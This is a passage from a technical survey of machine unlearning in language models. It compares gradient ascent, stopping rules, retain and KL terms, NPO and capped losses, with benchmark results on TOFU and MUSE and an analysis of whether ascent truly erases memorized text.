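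A privacy leakage target does not protect against a model losing all its abilities. Such a model assigns equally low probability to all text, so the attack cannot distinguish text it was trained on from text it never saw. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, ran plain gradient ascent on the MUSE news articles with Llama 2 7B. Privacy leakage, multiplied by 100, went from −99.8 to 20.2, much closer to the ideal of zero. But the model's answers to questions about the retain set had no overlap with the correct ones, compared with 55.3 percent for the retrained model. Any target that concerns only the forget text needs a second measure of what the model can still do.

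### A ceiling on the loss, and the advice to continue

The training loop already computes the forget-set loss, so stopping when it reaches a ceiling adds almost no computation. A sensible ceiling is the original model's average loss on comparable unseen text. The 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo model has a perplexity of 11.5 on the Pile, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.4 per token.

However, a model can still remember most of a passage when its average loss is high. Suppose the model assigns almost no probability to 24 tokens of a 200-token passage, with a loss of 20 each, and still predicts the other 176 with near certainty. The average loss is 2.4, which meets the ceiling, but the memorization accuracy is 88 percent.

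Yao and colleagues give almost the opposite advice. They recommend continuing for three to five times more batches after the loss shoots up, because their model kept giving harmful answers long after that point.

The two recommendations differ because their aims differ. Jang and colleagues want the model to treat a particular passage like text it has never seen, so they can stop once it does, and any further steps risk damage for no benefit. Yao and colleagues want to stop a whole class of behaviour and accept blank answers, so a very high loss on the forget text doesn't mean they have gone too far. They can continue as long as the model still behaves acceptably on ordinary prompts.

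The advice to continue therefore suits runs that aim at suppression and include a loss term that protects those prompts, as their full method does. It is dangerous for plain ascent and wrong for anyone who wants the model to match a retrained one.

### A floor on general ability

Another rule is to stop once the model's general ability has fallen by an agreed amount. This limits the damage directly, but it doesn't measure whether the model has forgotten the text, and it works only if the test of general ability can detect the damage.

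Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests often cannot show that unlearning has damaged a model's ability to write. In three of the five runs that took the smallest GPT-Neo model to the forgetting target, accuracy on the nine tests ended at 41.5, 42.0 and 42.0 percent, close to the original 43.4. The dialogue scores of the same three runs fell from 9.4 to 7.1, 2.2 and 1.5. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few given answers, which it can still do when it can no longer write a reply. The run with the highest dialogue score was also the shortest, at 13 steps, while the other two took 15 and 20.

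Perplexity is more sensitive, but the choice of text matters. For the 1.3-billion-weight model, perplexity on the Pile was almost the same at the two stopping points (15.6 and 15.8), although the dialogue score fell by three points between them. On Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it rose from 20.3 to 26.8. Across the six averages for the three models, perplexity on Wikitext rose by less than 35 percent wherever the dialogue score improved or stayed within half a point of the original, and by more than 35 percent wherever the score fell further. Perplexity on the Pile does not separate the cases in this way, possibly because the forget passages came from the Pile, so ascent raised the loss on similar text even when the model could still hold a conversation. Six averages from small models are weak evidence for an exact limit, but they suggest that the test text should come from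 a source unrelated to the forget set.

A model may also reach the floor before it has forgotten the target text. Li and colleagues asked their model 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the names of capitals and chemical symbols, before and after unlearning with NPO. At $K = 100$, correct answers had fallen from 43 to 37, though chance could account for part of that drop, and the model still recalled 88 percent of the planted phrases. At $K = 400$, it answered 29 questions correctly and recalled 73 percent of the phrases. A strict floor would have ended this run while the model still recalled most of the phrases, and no checkpoint would have both forgotten them and preserved the model's general knowledge.

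### The peak of forget quality

Stopping when forget quality peaks gives the run's closest match to the retrained model, at least on this one statistic. The peak is brief, and on the smallest TOFU task it came at the sixth step. The experimenter can recognise a peak only after passing it, so this rule also requires saving the weights from earlier steps.

Stopping at the peak may still produce a failed model. On the larger TOFU tasks, it would select the least bad of several unsuccessful models.

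The main problem with this approach is that it needs a retrained model. Producing one takes little compute for TOFU but not for text from pretraining, and an owner who had such a model could use it instead of unlearning. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues still plotted each method at its peak, which is possible in a benchmark but doesn't help someone handling a real deletion request.

A developer can instead rehearse the unlearning on invented text that resembles the forget set in length and style. This requires training one copy of the model on the invented text and a reference copy without it, then finding where forget quality peaks during unlearning. The number of steps to the peak varies so much from case to case that it probably won't carry over to the real forget set. The memorization accuracy at the peak may carry over better, and the developer can use it to check the target from unseen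 text.

### A protocol

The procedure below sets a target from unseen text and a limit on general damage. Its numbers are judgements based on the results above and need adjusting for each model.

1. **Set the target.** Collect a few hundred unseen passages of the same kind and length as the forget set. Measure the original model's memorization accuracy on each one, and record the average and the 95th percentile. The forget set meets the target when its average is no higher than the unseen average and no single passage is above the 95th percentile. The second condition catches a passage that hides behind the others.
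2. **Set the damage limit.** Measure the original model's loss on a fixed sample of text from a source unrelated to the forget set. Allow a rise of at most 0.3 per token, which is a rise in perplexity of about 35 percent. Generate replies to a few ordinary prompts as well, because the loss can miss a broken conversation.
3. **Save often.** If the run is likely to take fewer than 20 steps, save and measure after every step, and otherwise at least 20 times over the expected length. One checkpoint per epoch is too few. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared ten checkpoints for each method on a part of the MUSE news articles, but left gradient ascent out of this because it performed poorly after the first epoch. For a model of seven billion weights at two bytes each, a copy takes 14 gigabytes, so it is practical to keep only the last few. With adapters,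 the copies are much smaller.
4. **Go back when a step does too much.** The loop below restores the last good weights and continues with smaller steps.

```
saved = starting weights
repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    take one step of gradient ascent
    if the loss on unrelated text has risen by more than 0.3,
       or memorization accuracy is below two thirds of the target:
        restore saved, halve the learning rate, reset the optimizer
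        after the third halving: stop and report failure
    else:
        saved = current weights
        if the forget set meets the target: stop and keep saved
```

The condition about two thirds of the target detects overshoot, which a smaller step can often avoid. Resetting the optimizer discards Adam's old running averages, as it does between chunks. If the program halves the learning rate three times and the model still breaks the limit before it forgets the text, plain ascent is probably the wrong method for it. Continuing to the target would only hide the failure.

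When the loop ends with a usable model, the next step is to compute extraction likelihood on the forget set and read the model's continuations. Final scores for general ability should come from tests that weren't used to decide when to stop, because the loop selected a checkpoint that does well on the text it monitored.

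## Adding terms that slow or limit the damage

If plain gradient ascent ruins a model before the model forgets the text, stopping earlier doesn't help, and the developer has to change the training objective. Some methods add a second objective that preserves the model's other knowledge. Others modify the ascent so that it disturbs less of the network or weakens as the model forgets the text.

### Retain training and the KL penalty

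Gradient difference (GradDiff), which adds ordinary training on a retain set to the ascent, is one case of a general loss that the program minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_F(\theta) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta) + \lambda_K\,\mathcal{K}_R(\theta) + \lambda_A\,\mathcal{L}_A(\theta).$$

The first term is gradient ascent. $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the prediction loss on the retain set, $\mathcal{K}_R$ penalizes changes in the model's predictions on retain text, and $\mathcal{L}_A$ trains the model to give random answers to the forget prompts. Plain ascent sets the weights $\lambda_R$, $\lambda_K$ and $\lambda_A$ to zero, GradDiff uses only $\lambda_R$, and Yao and colleagues use $\lambda_K$ and $\lambda_A$.

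Each GradDiff step computes gradients on both a forget batch and a retain batch, which takes roughly twice the computation of gradient ascent alone. The developer also needs suitable text for the retain batches.

The KL penalty compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$\mathcal{K}_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_R} \sum_t \sum_v p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x_{<t})\, \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}.$$

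The penalty uses the original model's predictions as its target, so it needs no correct answers, and it covers every token the model might choose. It requires a second copy of the model in memory unless the run uses adapters, which the program can switch off to get the original predictions.

The strength of the penalty depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the original model divides its probability evenly between two tokens, and the damaged model gives 0.999 to one of them. The formula above, which Yao and colleagues use, gives a divergence of 2.76, and the value keeps growing as the damaged model becomes more certain. Zhang and colleagues swap the distributions, which gives 0.685 and can never exceed 0.693 here, so their penalty does little to prevent the extreme certainty that ascent produces.

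Neither protective term has much effect until ascent has begun to do damage. At the starting weights, the gradient of the KL penalty is exactly zero, and the gradient of the retain loss is small if the model has already trained on the retain text.

Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on normal text did not preserve performance well and that the KL penalty worked best. They also advise using normal text in the same format as the text to be forgotten, for example other question-answer pairs when the model is unlearning question-answer pairs.

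Pang and colleagues later used each method to unlearn two TOFU authors and found little difference between the terms. The table gives forget quality, which must exceed 0.05, and model utility.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: forget quality | Utility | OPT-2.7B: forget quality | Utility | Phi-1.5: forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | below 0.001 | 0.624 | 0.001 | 0.511 | 0.001 | 0.520 |
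| Plain ascent | 0.007 | 0.599 | 0.054 | 0.485 | 0.054 | 0.506 |
| GradDiff | 0.007 | 0.600 | 0.097 | 0.483 | 0.029 | 0.512 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 0.003 | 0.599 | 0.014 | 0.479 | 0.054 | 0.509 |
| Full method of Yao and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.600 | 0.007 | 0.185 | 0.014 | 0.511 |

GradDiff and the KL penalty changed utility by less than 0.01 in either direction, but plain ascent had done little harm for them to prevent in these short runs. The full method of Yao and colleagues, with its two extra terms, badly damaged OPT-2.7B. Adding protective terms therefore does not guarantee a safer run, at least without new tuning for each model.

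Adding a retain term has sometimes failed to delay the collapse of gradient ascent at all. In the TOFU runs of Zhang and colleagues, forget quality peaked at the sixth step with or without the term.

### Whether a combined run comes to rest

In the earlier two-token example, a retain term can keep the innocent prompt, which overlaps with the forget prompt by 10 percent, at its starting probability of 0.9. Suppose the innocent prompt is in the retain set and $\lambda_R = 1$. Once the model has unlearned the forget prompt, ascent lowers the innocent prompt's margin by 0.1 per step, and the retain term raises it by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the innocent prompt's current probability. These two effects balance at $p = 0.9$, however long the run lasts. A KL penalty of the same weight would hold the innocent prompt at 0.8.

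The forget prompt's margin keeps falling, by 0.99 per step instead of 1. A second innocent prompt, which overlaps with the forget prompt but with nothing in the retain set, still drops in probability to about 0.3 after forty steps, almost exactly as under plain ascent, even though the retain loss would look perfect throughout.

In this example GradDiff never converges. Prediction losses eventually grow in proportion to how far a score has moved, so GradDiff is certain to converge only if every direction that raises the forget loss eventually raises the weighted retain loss faster. Nothing guarantees this for a network with billions of weights and a retain set of a few thousand passages.

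Yin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2026. They treat GradDiff and thirteen other methods as minimizing a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, and they study the points where the gradients of the two terms cancel. Their argument depends on the retain term keeping the probability of the correct token above some minimum, which it should do because the forget and retain texts share wording. They can explain this minimum for losses whose gradient shrinks as a token is forgotten, but for GradDiff they only assume it. They acknowledge that the minimum would disappear if the two texts had no wording in common.

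To test the idea, they measured an answer margin on the TOFU task that removes 20 authors. The margin is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most probable other token, at the position in each answer where the model is least certain. At a margin of −4, the other token is about 55 times as probable as the correct one.

| Llama 3 model | GradDiff | NPO | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
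| 1 billion weights | −2.33 | −2.03 | −4.01 |
| 3 billion weights | −1.55 | −1.64 | −4.17 |
| 8 billion weights | −5.42 | −2.36 | −4.93 |

Under plain ascent, the margin falls towards minus infinity and utility collapses within tens of steps. With GradDiff, the two smaller models did not reach the retrained model's margin, and the smallest kept a utility of 0.470. The largest model passed it and its utility collapsed, which Yin and colleagues attribute to destruction instead of controlled forgetting.

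These margins were measured at the end of each run, so they do not show whether the weights would have kept changing with more steps. GradDiff may converge under some settings, but the 8-billion-weight result shows that a developer cannot rely on it to do so.

### Random answers

The random-answer term trains the model to respond to each forget prompt with unrelated answers drawn from the ordinary data, which gives it something to write in place of the unwanted text.

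At the first token of the answer, the random-answer term counteracts the growing lead that ascent gives to one wrong token. Ascent pushes the logit of each wrong token $v$ up with strength $p_v$, while the random-answer term pushes it down with strength $\lambda_A\, p_v$ and steadily raises the logits of tokens that begin one of the random answers. When $\lambda_A$ is above one, the lead no longer reinforces itself. After the first token, the random and unwanted answers contain different words, so the two terms act on different predictions and the random-answer term counteracts ascent only indirectly.

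Yao and colleagues tested the term on harmful prompts, with the KL penalty apparently active in both versions. A separate scoring model rated the answers to ordinary questions, and another measure compared them with the original model's answers. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers (%) | Rating on ordinary questions | Similarity to original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
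| OPT-1.3B | None | 47 | −3.60 | −0.78 |
| | Ascent | 1 | −3.84 | −1.03 |
| | Ascent with random answers | 6 | −2.98 | −0.94 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5 | −3.61 | −0.83 |
| | Ascent | 1.5 | −3.28 | −1.00 |
| | Ascent with random answers | 3 | −2.96 | −1.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 54 | −3.34 | −0.42 |
| | Ascent | 2 | −4.25 | −0.69 |
| | Ascent with random answers | 1 | −3.44 | −1.32 |

The rating improved for all three models. Yao and colleagues suggest that training on grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, helps a model stay coherent. But similarity to the original answers improved only for OPT-1.3B, and it fell sharply for Llama 2. Both OPT models ended with higher ratings than the original models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to chance in sampling for OPT-1.3B, so small differences in rating mean little.

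On the harmful prompts, only OPT-1.3B began to write varied text, with diversity rising from 0.118 to 0.832. On the Harry Potter passages, all three models still repeated a single character. The random answers add one more set of forward and backward passes per step, and the ascent term still has no limit.

### Smaller forget steps

A developer can also make the ascent weaker than the retain training. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the update

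$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{init}} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_R + c\,\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_F,$$

where $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales down the ascent. The vector $\theta_{\text{init}}$ contains fresh random weights at every step, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to keep.

On its own, a smaller $c$ mainly makes the ascent easier to control. In the two-token example, the harm to an unprotected prompt depends on the total amount of ascent, so ten steps at a tenth of the strength do as much damage as one step at full strength. A smaller $c$ gives a retain term more time to repair what it covers, but it doesn't reduce damage to the rest of the model at an equal degree of forgetting.

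Mixing in random weights does more, because it constantly shrinks the old weights and so bounds how far they can move. Tran and Woo worked with image classifiers and image generators. A language model depends on long pretraining, and pulling all its weights towards random values would probably erase some of what it learned unless $\alpha$ were extremely close to one.

### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

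Ascent harms the retain set when the forget gradient $g_F$ points partly along the retain gradient $g_R$. Gradient surgery, a technique that Bae and colleagues applied to unlearning in 2023, subtracts that part before each step:

$$\bar g_F = g_F - \frac{g_R \cdot g_F}{g_R \cdot g_R}\, g_R, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \bar g_F.$$

The new direction is perpendicular to $g_R$, so to a first approximation the step leaves the retain loss alone. The approximation has a remainder of

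$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \bar g_F^{\top} H \bar g_F,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. Doubling the learning rate quadruples this remainder. That fits the warning of Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, that surgery reduces the damage but still needs a carefully tuned learning rate to avoid catastrophic forgetting, by which they mean the loss of knowledge far beyond the forget set. They add that simply alternating one ascent step with one retain step does not prevent it either.

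Gradient surgery needs an extra backward pass and memory for a second gradient as large as the model's trainable weights. It also has two weaknesses in language models. The retain gradient comes from a small batch and is mostly noise in a well-trained model, so surgery may protect the wrong direction. Adam then rescales each weight's step separately, so the step is no longer perpendicular to $g_R$.

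Mandal and Gottwald propose the reverse operation. They take an ordinary training step on the retain set after removing the part that lies along $g_F$, so to a first approximation the step doesn't change the forget loss. The model forgets as a side effect of further training, without any ascent. They also add a penalty that pushes the two gradients towards being perpendicular. They report that these versions avoided catastrophic forgetting and worked over a wide range of learning rates. Their experiments removed whole classes from image generators, such as one digit or all male faces, and they say they do not address removing single sentences from a language model.

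### Label smoothing

In October 2025, Pang and colleagues adapted label smoothing, a technique that spreads a training target over several labels instead of one. Their smoothed gradient ascent pairs every forget example with $K - 1$ "normal" examples and gives all $K$ of them weights that depend on a smoothing rate $r$:

$$\text{forget: } -\left(1 - \tfrac{K-1}{K}\,r\right), \qquad \text{each normal example: } -\tfrac{r}{K}.$$

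A negative weight means ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. Setting $r = 0$ gives plain ascent. With $K = 4$ and $r = -0.4$, the forget example has weight −1.3 and each normal example has weight +0.1. The paper's equations are inconsistent about the sign of $r$, and the weights given here follow its label formula.

For TOFU, the normal examples were the retain questions most similar to the forget question, or a safe reply such as "I don't know" if no retain question was similar enough. For news articles and the Harry Potter books, GPT-4o-mini wrote similar but harmless text. The method amounts to GradDiff with a retain set chosen separately for each forget example. This protects neighbouring knowledge that a general retain set often does not cover.

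The weights always add up to −1, so ascent outweighs the training on normal text at every negative $r$. The two approach equal strength only as $r$ becomes very negative.

Pang and colleagues also derive a formula for the best $r$, which they take to be the value that gives the shortest update. This value changes as the weights change, so they fix $r$ at the start and use the formula only to predict its sign. A short update can also still do harm. The table gives their results for removing two TOFU authors.

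| $r$ | Llama-2-7B: forget quality | Utility | OPT-2.7B: forget quality | Utility | Phi-1.5: forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.603 | 0.029 | 0.474 | 0.014 | 0.509 |
| 0 (plain ascent) | 0.007 | 0.599 | 0.054 | 0.485 | 0.054 | 0.506 |
| −0.4 | 0.007 | 0.603 | 0.097 | 0.486 | 0.097 | 0.509 |
| −2 | 0.003 | 0.605 | 0.266 | 0.478 | 0.097 | 0.512 |
| −4 | 0.003 | 0.605 | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.097 | 0.510 |
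| −8 | 0.001 | 0.606 | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.054 | 0.507 |

The clear gain was on OPT-2.7B, where forget quality rose from 0.054 to 0.405. At the same setting, the overlap between the model's retain-set answers and the correct ones fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On Llama-2-7B, no smoothing rate beat plain ascent on forget quality, and all failed the test.

The gain on Phi-1.5 is the smallest the test can measure. With 40 questions, the gap between the two cumulative distributions can change only in steps of 1/40, and the p-values of 0.054 and 0.097 correspond to gaps of 12/40 and 11/40, which are one step apart.

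Plain ascent did not collapse in any of these runs, so they say nothing about whether smoothing prevents collapse. Its ascent term remains unlimited.

### A push that fades: NPO

Negative preference optimization is the best-known fix. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by deleting the preferred one. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to a whole forget answer and $\pi_0$ the probability that the original gave it, the loss is

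$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a separate weight for each answer,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}}.$$

$W$ equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. When the probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.002 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.67 at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both powers approach 1, so $W$ approaches 1 and the update becomes plain gradient ascent. A small $\beta$ therefore brings back most of the danger. The method also needs one pass of the original model over the forget set, and the program can store the results.

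Because $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the whole answer, the update can shrink early. If each token in a 20-token answer loses about 29 percent of its probability, the whole answer becomes about a thousand times less probable. At $\beta = 1$ the update has then almost vanished, although each token is still fairly likely.

Zhang and colleagues also added a retain term to NPO and varied its weight from 0 to 5 on the task that removes 20 authors. As the weight increased, utility rose steadily, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and then declined. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. Larger forget sets needed larger weights. With a weight of 5 for forgetting half of TOFU and 12 for forgetting nine tenths of it, forget quality passed 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55.

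### Choosing which words to unlearn

NPO gives every word of an answer the same weight, including words that the model needs elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore split each answer into unwanted words, such as a birthplace, and general words. One method hides each word in turn and counts it as general if DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, guesses it from the question and the rest of the answer. The other uses ChatGPT to mark the words.

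Running NPO on ten TOFU authors for ten epochs, about 60 steps, cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When the loss was restricted to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74 percent. The prediction loss on the general words rose even though no term targeted them, which shows that the damage spreads through shared weights. Adding ordinary training on the general words kept their loss low and slowed the decline in utility considerably, with similar forget quality.

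The last change replaces the probability in NPO with the logit of the unwanted word. Raising other tokens' logits lowers a word's probability but not its own logit, so doing this no longer reduces the loss. Lowering every logit by the same amount still reduces the loss, though it changes no prediction. In the experiments, the complete method changed the model's predictions on both sets less than did NPO with word selection and general-word training, and it kept most of the utility.

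The selection step requires one labelling pass over the forget set and depends on the quality of the labels. It works better for names and dates than for a novel, where the protected expression lies in the order of ordinary words.

### Losses that switch off

A capped loss has a point at which its push becomes zero. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use the entropy $H(p_t)$ of the model's prediction at each position $t$ of the forget text, which is high when the model is uncertain:

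$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\right).$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Minimizing the loss raises the entropy at a position until it reaches $\tau \log V$, after which that position contributes no gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and $\tau = 0.5$, this happens when the entropy equals that of a choice among about 180 equally likely tokens. The loss replaces ascent with an entropy target, and it counteracts the false certainty that ascent produces.

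BLADE combines this loss with two more protections. Before every forget step, it takes several faster training steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage. The forget step then includes a penalty if the retain loss exceeds a budget, and the penalty's weight rises quickly after a violation and falls slowly afterwards. BLADE trains only adapters, about 0.2 percent of the weights of a seven-billion-weight model. It ends the run when the forget loss has almost stopped changing, a stopping rule that doesn't work for plain ascent.

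On TOFU with a one-billion-weight Llama model, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on all three tasks, averaged over five seeds. The next best method scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80. The score is the harmonic mean of utility and two measures of how little the model reproduces the forget answers. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, BLADE scored 0.82 and the next best method 0.75. But on a three-billion-weight model, the strongest competing method scored slightly higher than BLADE on the two larger TOFU tasks.

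A model can raise this composite score by suppressing answers. On the smallest TOFU task, a model retrained without the two authors' data scored only 0.655, because it still guesses plausible answers that overlap with the true ones. BLADE's higher score therefore cannot mean that it matches retraining more closely. Pushing the model towards uncertainty at every position also makes it less certain of easy words, such as "in" after "born".

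Yin and colleagues built a different switch, with a push proportional to $\sigma(5\,(m - m^*))$. Here $m$ is a token's current margin, $m^*$ is its target margin, taken from a retrained model, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid factor is 0.99 when the margin is one unit above the target and 0.007 when it is one unit below. They applied this as a short extra stage after each of their fourteen methods.

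The stage reduced the margins, but average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same program scored both versions. The margin loss can therefore do a lot of damage before it switches off. A KL penalty on unrelated instructions limited the harm. In a comparison of variants, utility was 0.149 with the penalty and 0.091 with the margin loss alone.

### Avoiding collapse or postponing it

Only the capped losses are designed to stop the ascent. NPO's gradient shrinks without reaching zero, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the weights still drifting at a logarithmic rate, so in principle NPO only delays collapse. In practice, that delay may be enough for a short run. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO's forget quality plateaued and stayed level over ten epochs, and that NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 when forgetting 20 authors.

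Later results are less reassuring. The fall from 0.76 to 0.11 in Zhou and colleagues' runs happened on the same benchmark over the same number of epochs, probably without a retain term. Yin and colleagues measured a utility of 0.300 for NPO on their smallest model, compared with 0.470 for GradDiff. Models of the same architecture retrained without the smaller forget sets score about 0.60.

Settings can determine whether a method collapses. PDU, a 2025 method that adjusts the weight of its retain term during training, had zero utility when Yin and colleagues tested it on the one-billion-weight model with 20 authors to forget. In a paper from the same summer, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran PDU on the same model and task and reported a composite score of 0.797, which is possible only if utility was at least 0.57.

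Toufikuzzaman and colleagues reported the toughest test so far in August 2026. Using MUSE's news articles, they made the forget set four times larger and, separately, sent four unlearning requests in a row. The strongest competing method collapsed under both conditions, while BLADE stayed stable. This supports the idea that a loss with a zero point can avoid collapse, but BLADE's own developers ran the tests. Four requests is also a short series, given that the Mistral model in the book-removal experiments did not fail until the fourth.

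A developer can check a particular set-up by running it on a spare copy of the model for twice as many steps as planned, at a constant learning rate. If the loss on unrelated text has levelled off by the end, the added terms have probably stopped the damage from growing. If the loss is still rising, they have only slowed the damage, and the run needs the same frequent checks and damage limit as plain gradient ascent.

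## Testing whether the text was forgotten or only suppressed

Gradient ascent can leave a model that writes fluently, keeps its general abilities and no longer reproduces the forget set. The model may have lost that text, or it may still store it but no longer produce it. The usual justification for the method, which treats ascent as training in reverse, suggests that the text is lost.

### Does ascent reverse training?

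Training on a passage subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the weights, so adding that amount back should move them to where they would have been without the passage. This is nearly right if the model trained on the passage last and the step was small, because the gradient has hardly changed since.

In most real models, the original training steps started from other weights, came in another order and alternated with steps on other text. A model with a single weight $w$ shows the effect. Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The forget example has the loss $(w-4)^2/2$, which pulls the weight towards 4, and the retain example has the loss $w^2/2$, which pulls it towards 0. A step on the forget example moves the weight from 0 to 2, and a step on the retain example then moves it back to 1. Without the forget example, the weight would have stayed at 0.

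| Way of removing the forget example | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Retraining without it | 0 |
| One ascent step from the final weight | −0.5 |
| Subtracting the original step | −1 |
| Two ascent steps | −2.75 |

The retain step had already undone half of the forget step, so subtracting the whole forget step removes too much. One ascent step also misses 0, because it uses the gradient at 1 instead of at 0. The second ascent step doesn't correspond to any step in training, and every further step moves the weight farther from 0.

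Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found that gradient ascent had the most difficulty undoing what a model had learned last. If ascent retraced the path of training, the last thing learned should be the easiest to undo. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, the TOFU author profiles, mathematics and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other stages in the same order. They then ran one epoch of gradient ascent on the refusals and measured how far the average log-probability of refusing, across about twenty wordings, had fallen.

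For Llama 3.2 1B, it fell by 5.3 to 7.9 when other training had followed the refusals and by only 0.18 when the refusals came last. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 7.2 to 14.9 when other training had followed and by 2.9 when the refusals came last. All five models forgot least under ascent when the refusals came last. The small gradient of freshly learned text probably explains part of this, but some of the Llama models diverged even though they had started with almost identical predictions. The order of training also affected the damage. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

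### When one reversed step is close enough

Thudi and colleagues' expansion of training, described earlier, also gives a condition under which adding back a single gradient works. The part of a passage's influence that this leaves behind is roughly

$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert}{t} \cdot \sigma \cdot \frac{t(t-1)}{2},$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps, $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert$ is the distance the weights moved, and $\sigma$ is the average over training of the loss's sharpest curvature. The leftover is zero after a single training step, or if the loss has no curvature, and in their experiments it grew almost in proportion to $t$.

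Thudi and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual distance between the weights after unlearning and after retraining. Across series of runs with two image classifiers and with DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews, the correlation between estimate and distance ranged from 0.81 to 0.998. They removed one batch with one step, using the gradient at the final weights, so the experiments resemble the first step of a GA run.

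The same analysis led to a training penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting point by limiting how widely the model's outputs spread. On the film reviews, the penalty cut the distance from the retrained weights from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92 percent. A stronger penalty reduced the distance only slightly more, to 0.43, and lowered accuracy to 87 percent.

A developer who expects deletion requests could therefore save the starting weights, fine-tune briefly at a low learning rate, and later remove a batch with one step.

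### What the proofs cover

*Ascent Fails to Forget*, by Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), covers random forget sets, a form of logistic regression and a model with two weights, and it studies only the models' outputs. Its limitations section says that an extension to multi-layer networks would be valuable but technically difficult. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* overstates this result when it credits the paper with proving that gradient ascent systematically fails to forget in overparameterized networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their data. The survey also says that ascent leaves the internal representations largely intact, which the paper does not examine.

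If the forget set $F$ is drawn at random from the training data, a model retrained without it should be as accurate on $F$ as on a test set, because it has seen neither. The probability that the two accuracies differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$. With 1,000 forget examples, a gap of five percentage points or more has a probability of at most 1.3 percent. If the retrained model gets 90 percent of test examples right, an unlearned model that gets every forget example wrong does not behave like the retrained model.

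The second result is about GradDiff-style training, which combines gradient descent on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set. The model is a logistic regression with an exponential loss and a penalty on large weights. Suppose it has one weight, the retain examples lie at +1 with a positive label, and the forget examples lie at −1 with a negative label. Fitting either group requires a positive weight. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the original weight is about 1.75, and retraining on the retain examples alone gives the same value. In the combined objective, the two gradients cancel and the penalty pulls the weight to 0, where the model gives both labels equal probability on every example. Every step moves away from the retrained model, so early stopping can't help.

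Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a version of this for many weights, under conditions on the size of the forget set and its correlation with the retain set. In their example with two weights, the combined objective leads to a class boundary that gets 10 of the 12 remaining points right instead of 11. That boundary is a local minimum, so further training on the retain set may not repair it. These proofs show that ascent can fail when forget and retain data resemble each other, as they do in language, but they don't rule out success for a particular transformer.

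Yu and colleagues do have a theorem about an overparameterized model, but the model is linear regression. Take two models that trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and run the same ascent on both. After $t$ steps, the difference between their weights is

$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^{\top} X_U\right)^{t} \Delta\theta_0,$$

where $X_U$ contains the $k$ forget inputs. Each step multiplies the part of the difference that lies along the forget inputs by a factor above one, so the two models' predictions drift apart exponentially. At most one of them can end up close to a given retrained model. A method that uses only the final weights and the forget set can't tell which history it is dealing with, so it can't reach that target for both.

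The exponential rate depends on the squared loss, whose gradient grows with the error. A language model's prediction loss has a bounded gradient with respect to each logit, so the drift there should be slower. The conclusion also assumes that both training orders have the same retrained model as their target. If each model's target had instead been trained in the same order as that model, the theorem would not rule out both models reaching their targets.

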